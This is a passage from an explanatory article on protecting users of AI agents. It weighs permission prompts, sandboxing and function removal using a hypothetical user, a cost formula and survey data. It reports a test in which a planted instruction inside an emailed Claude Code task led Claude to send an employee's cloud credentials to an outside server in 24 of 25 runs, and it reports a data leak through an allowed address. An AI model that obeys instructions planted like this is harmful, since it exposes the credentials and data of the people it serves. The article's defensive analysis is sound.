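In Sam's case, an 84% reduction would leave 16 prompts a day. The table compares this with a design that prompts Sam only once a day, for an especially serious action. It assumes that a malicious request still arrives every 100 days and still produces a prompt.

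| Design | Prompts a day | Time spent answering | Prompts per malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 100 | 13 minutes | 10,000 |
| Sandbox | 16 | 2 minutes | 1,600 |
| Ask about one serious action | 1 | 8 seconds | 100 |

A ratio of one in 1,600 is still low enough for Sam to stop paying attention. The main advantage of the sandbox is that it would confine or block many malicious actions without prompting Sam.

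A boundary can also protect a user whom an attacker has deceived. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made Claude Code task that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee started the task, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. A confirmation prompt might not have helped much, because the employee believed the task was legitimate, but a limit on network destinations would have blocked the transfer anyway.

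Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need wider network access break the isolation. If a user has to approve an exception every few minutes, the sandbox no longer spares them from frequent prompts. The sandbox's boundary also has to be in the right place. Data once left Cowork, for example, through an Anthropic address on its list of permitted destinations.

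### When removal is easier to live with

Whether removal or confirmation is less trouble depends on how often the user really needs the function. Let t be the time it takes to answer a prompt, f the share of occasions on which the user needs the function, and r the extra time it takes to manage without it. Removal costs the user less time on average when

f × r < t

Suppose Sam needs an outside image in one answer out of 100 and would take two minutes to find it another way. Removing images would take up an average of 1.2 seconds of Sam's time per answer, while a prompt would take about 8 seconds, so Sam is better off without the images. Now suppose Sam needs half of the web pages an agent tries to open, and finding each one by hand also takes two minutes. Blocking the pages would take up an average of 60 seconds per page, so Sam would rather answer the prompts.

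Removal also spares Sam from having to stay alert or understand a technical request, and it lets an agent keep working while Sam is away. The formula leaves out these advantages. Many people seem to value this kind of protection. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment.

An argument against removing a function is that the software then refuses every request that needs it, including unusual but legitimate ones that a person could have approved. If no substitute exists, r has no limit and the task fails. Some people also want to make each decision themselves. In the same survey, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked. And if a vendor removes a function that people need every day, they may switch to a product that offers it without any protection.

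A vendor can reduce that risk by making exceptions narrow. Lockdown Mode's switch for a single chat restores every blocked function in that chat, even if Sam needs only one current web page. A better exception would open only the address Sam typed and leave the other restrictions on.
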